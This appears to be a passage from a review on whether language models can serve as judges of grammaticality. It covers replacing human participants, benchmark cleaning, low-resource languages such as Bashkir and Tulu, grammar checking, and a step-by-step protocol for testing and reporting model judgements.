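A verdict by itself gives almost no evidence that a model is reporting self-knowledge. A model that had only read about English grammar would give the same answer, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, however accurate the verdicts are. Better evidence would have to come from a comparison with a near-identical model, and the one such test for grammar found no sign of self-knowledge. The typical error is to ask a model "Would you say this?" and treat the reply as a self-report because it is in the first person.

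### Models in place of human judges

Replacing people with language models is appealing mainly because it is faster and cheaper. GPT-4o-mini finished Ferrazzo's sentence task in about 72 seconds per simulated participant, compared with an estimated 25 minutes for a person. Ferrazzo adds that researchers can't control how attentive online participants are, and that some may use chatbots to answer.

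Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023), in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, argue against using models in place of people in moral psychology. They were replying to Dillion and colleagues, who had found that davinci3's moral judgements correlated strongly with average human ratings. When a model gives a surprising answer about a new case, people might share its judgement, or the model might have reacted to an irrelevant feature of the prompt. The only way to find out is to ask people. Harding's team accepts that a model's answer can justify a small change in confidence, but notes that so can many sources of information that don't count as experimental data.

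The argument also applies to syntax, where the sentences that matter most to a theory are often new and odd. The team also objects that a model is a snapshot of past opinion, while moral views can shift within a few years. This objection applies less well to syntax because grammar usually changes more slowly, although the use of "themselves" for one person shows that it does change.

Researchers agree more about using models to prepare experiments. *Large Language Models for Psycholinguistic Plausibility Pretesting* (2024) finds that GPT-4's plausibility judgements correlate highly with people's, and recommends them for coarse screening of test sentences. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about metaphors, that models can help to rate the materials but people must remain the main subjects. An error at this stage does little harm if people judge the sentences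 later.

Screening can still distort a study if the researcher deletes whatever the model rejects. On BLiMP, Tang and Qu's three models agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs when choosing between two sentences, slightly more than a panel of five people did. But a program that just repeated the official labels would have agreed on about 94.5%. Checking is meant to find the bad labels, and a single person caught 47% of them, more than twice as many as the best of these models, but also wrongly flagged many good ones. When Tang and Qu combined both kinds of error in one score, the best model did as well as one person but not as well as three, though the comparison with three people is uncertain because there were only 19 bad labels.

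The false alarms tended to fall on pairs that other models also judged less accurately. Tang and Qu had Gemini rate the sentences one by one, in English and Quebec French, and looked at the pairs it flagged although most people supported the label. Ten other models were on average 18.9 percentage points less accurate on these pairs than on those Gemini accepted. Deleting everything Gemini flagged raised the ten models' accuracy by 5.6 points more than deleting pairs at random. Cleaning a benchmark this way removes many of the sentences that people can judge and models can't. Tang and Qu advise sending flagged pairs to human judges instead.

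High average agreement is not enough for experiments either. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication of 156 studies in psychology and management. Models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A linguist who relied on models alone could therefore find contrasts that speakers don't have.

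Hullman and colleagues prefer to combine the model's ratings with people's. Suppose a model rates 1,000 sentences at 5.2 on average, and people rate a random 100 of them. If people's ratings of those 100 average 0.4 lower than the model's, the estimate for all 1,000 is 5.2 − 0.4 = 4.8. This correction removes the model's average bias if the 100 sentences really are a random sample. It saves effort only if the model's errors vary less than people's ratings do.

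### Under-documented languages

Models would be most useful as substitutes for speakers who are hard to reach, but they are least reliable in those speakers' languages. Chen and Jumelet sorted their 101 languages by the amount of text online. In the 36 languages with the least text, the largest base model of each family gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability 65% of the time on average, compared with 98% in the seven languages with the most. Putting a short statement in the language itself before the sentence, equivalent to "This is a sentence in German", helped more in languages with little text, so a single method may underestimate a model's ability. Chen and Jumelet recommend reporting results from several methods.

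*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (Arabov and Khaybullina, 2026) compares three models' scores for 100 computer-generated texts in Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, with those of three native speakers. The correlation was 0.46 for grammar but only 0.16, which was not significant, for how correct the Bashkir was overall. The models' average grammar scores for the six systems that had written the texts also covered a narrower range (2.13 to 2.89) than the speakers' (1.16 to 2.94). *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that researchers still validate models used as judges mostly in English, and recommends checking them on a representative sample in the language concerned.

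Giving the model a grammar of the language creates a further problem. *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu* (2026) put rules of Tulu, a language of southern India, into the prompt, and performance fell by 47 percentage points when the rules were incorrect. The models were evidently using the rules, which is useful for producing text. But if a linguist supplies a draft grammar and then asks whether a sentence is grammatical, the answer will mostly reflect the draft.

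Models can still help draft a grammar. *Can LLMs Help Create Grammar?* (2025) describes a model that produced formal rules for Moklen, an endangered language, from bilingual dictionaries and translated sentences. The rules captured key structures but may be biased towards English grammar. Speakers can then accept or reject sentences that the rules predict.

### Grammar checking

When a model checks a text for errors, its warnings are more likely to be right if errors are common in that text. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sentences in an edited report have an error. At ChatGPT-4's rates from the table, a model would flag about 13 of them and 64 correct sentences, so only 17% of its warnings would be right. In a beginner's essay where half of the sentences have errors, 91% of its warnings would be right. The rates come from unusually difficult test sentences, and false alarms are probably rarer in ordinary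 prose, but warnings would still be less reliable in texts with fewer errors.

Some false alarms concern regional usage. In one of Tang and Qu's French pairs, 92% of the Quebec judges preferred "copinages" to "plugs" in a sentence about a broadcast. Six of Tang and Qu's seven ways of consulting the models failed to support that choice. An editor who knows the dialect can easily ignore such a warning, but a learner may change a sentence that was already good. A verdict alone is also a poor basis for marking an exam, because a student would lose marks for every false alarm.

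### A protocol for testing and reporting

| Step | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| Write matched pairs that differ only in the feature under test | Mistaking a reaction to length, rare words or odd meaning for a reaction to grammar |
| Use new sentences and keep them offline until the test | Crediting a model with a judgement it has read |
| Ask in several wordings, including one where "yes" means "ungrammatical" | Reporting the effect of one phrasing as a fact about the model |
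| Repeat each question in separate sessions | Mistaking random variation for an effect of the wording |
| Use equal numbers of good and bad sentences, and show pairs in both orders | Rewarding a preference for one answer or position |
| Give native speakers the same task and instructions | Holding the model to a key that people don't follow, or calling it human-like because it fits the key |
| Report the yes-rate and d' | Hiding a bias behind average accuracy |
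| Publish the raw answers | Leaving disputed scoring decisions impossible to check |
| Record the model version, date and settings | Comparing results from models that only share a name |

Researchers often don't test models on new sentences. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared models with human participants. Only one of those studies tested the models on new scenarios. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so the safest test sentences are ones written after a model's training ended.

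A modest version needs only 3,000 short answers per model, from 100 matched pairs shown as 200 single sentences in three wordings and five runs. If that is too many, it is better to drop runs than sentences, because extra runs reduce the standard error little. For a model that accepts about 80% of the ungrammatical sentences, the standard error of that rate is about six percentage points with 40 sentences and four with 100. Also showing the pairs side by side gives a result free of yes-bias, but the yes-rate and d' in the table have to come from the single sentences.

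Tang and Qu also fixed their main analyses before collecting answers, which prevents researchers from choosing the scoring rule that gives the result they hoped for. The full protocol can support conclusions about a construction, a model's grasp of a rule or the model's resemblance to people. A claim about self-knowledge would also require a near-identical second model and access to both models' probabilities.
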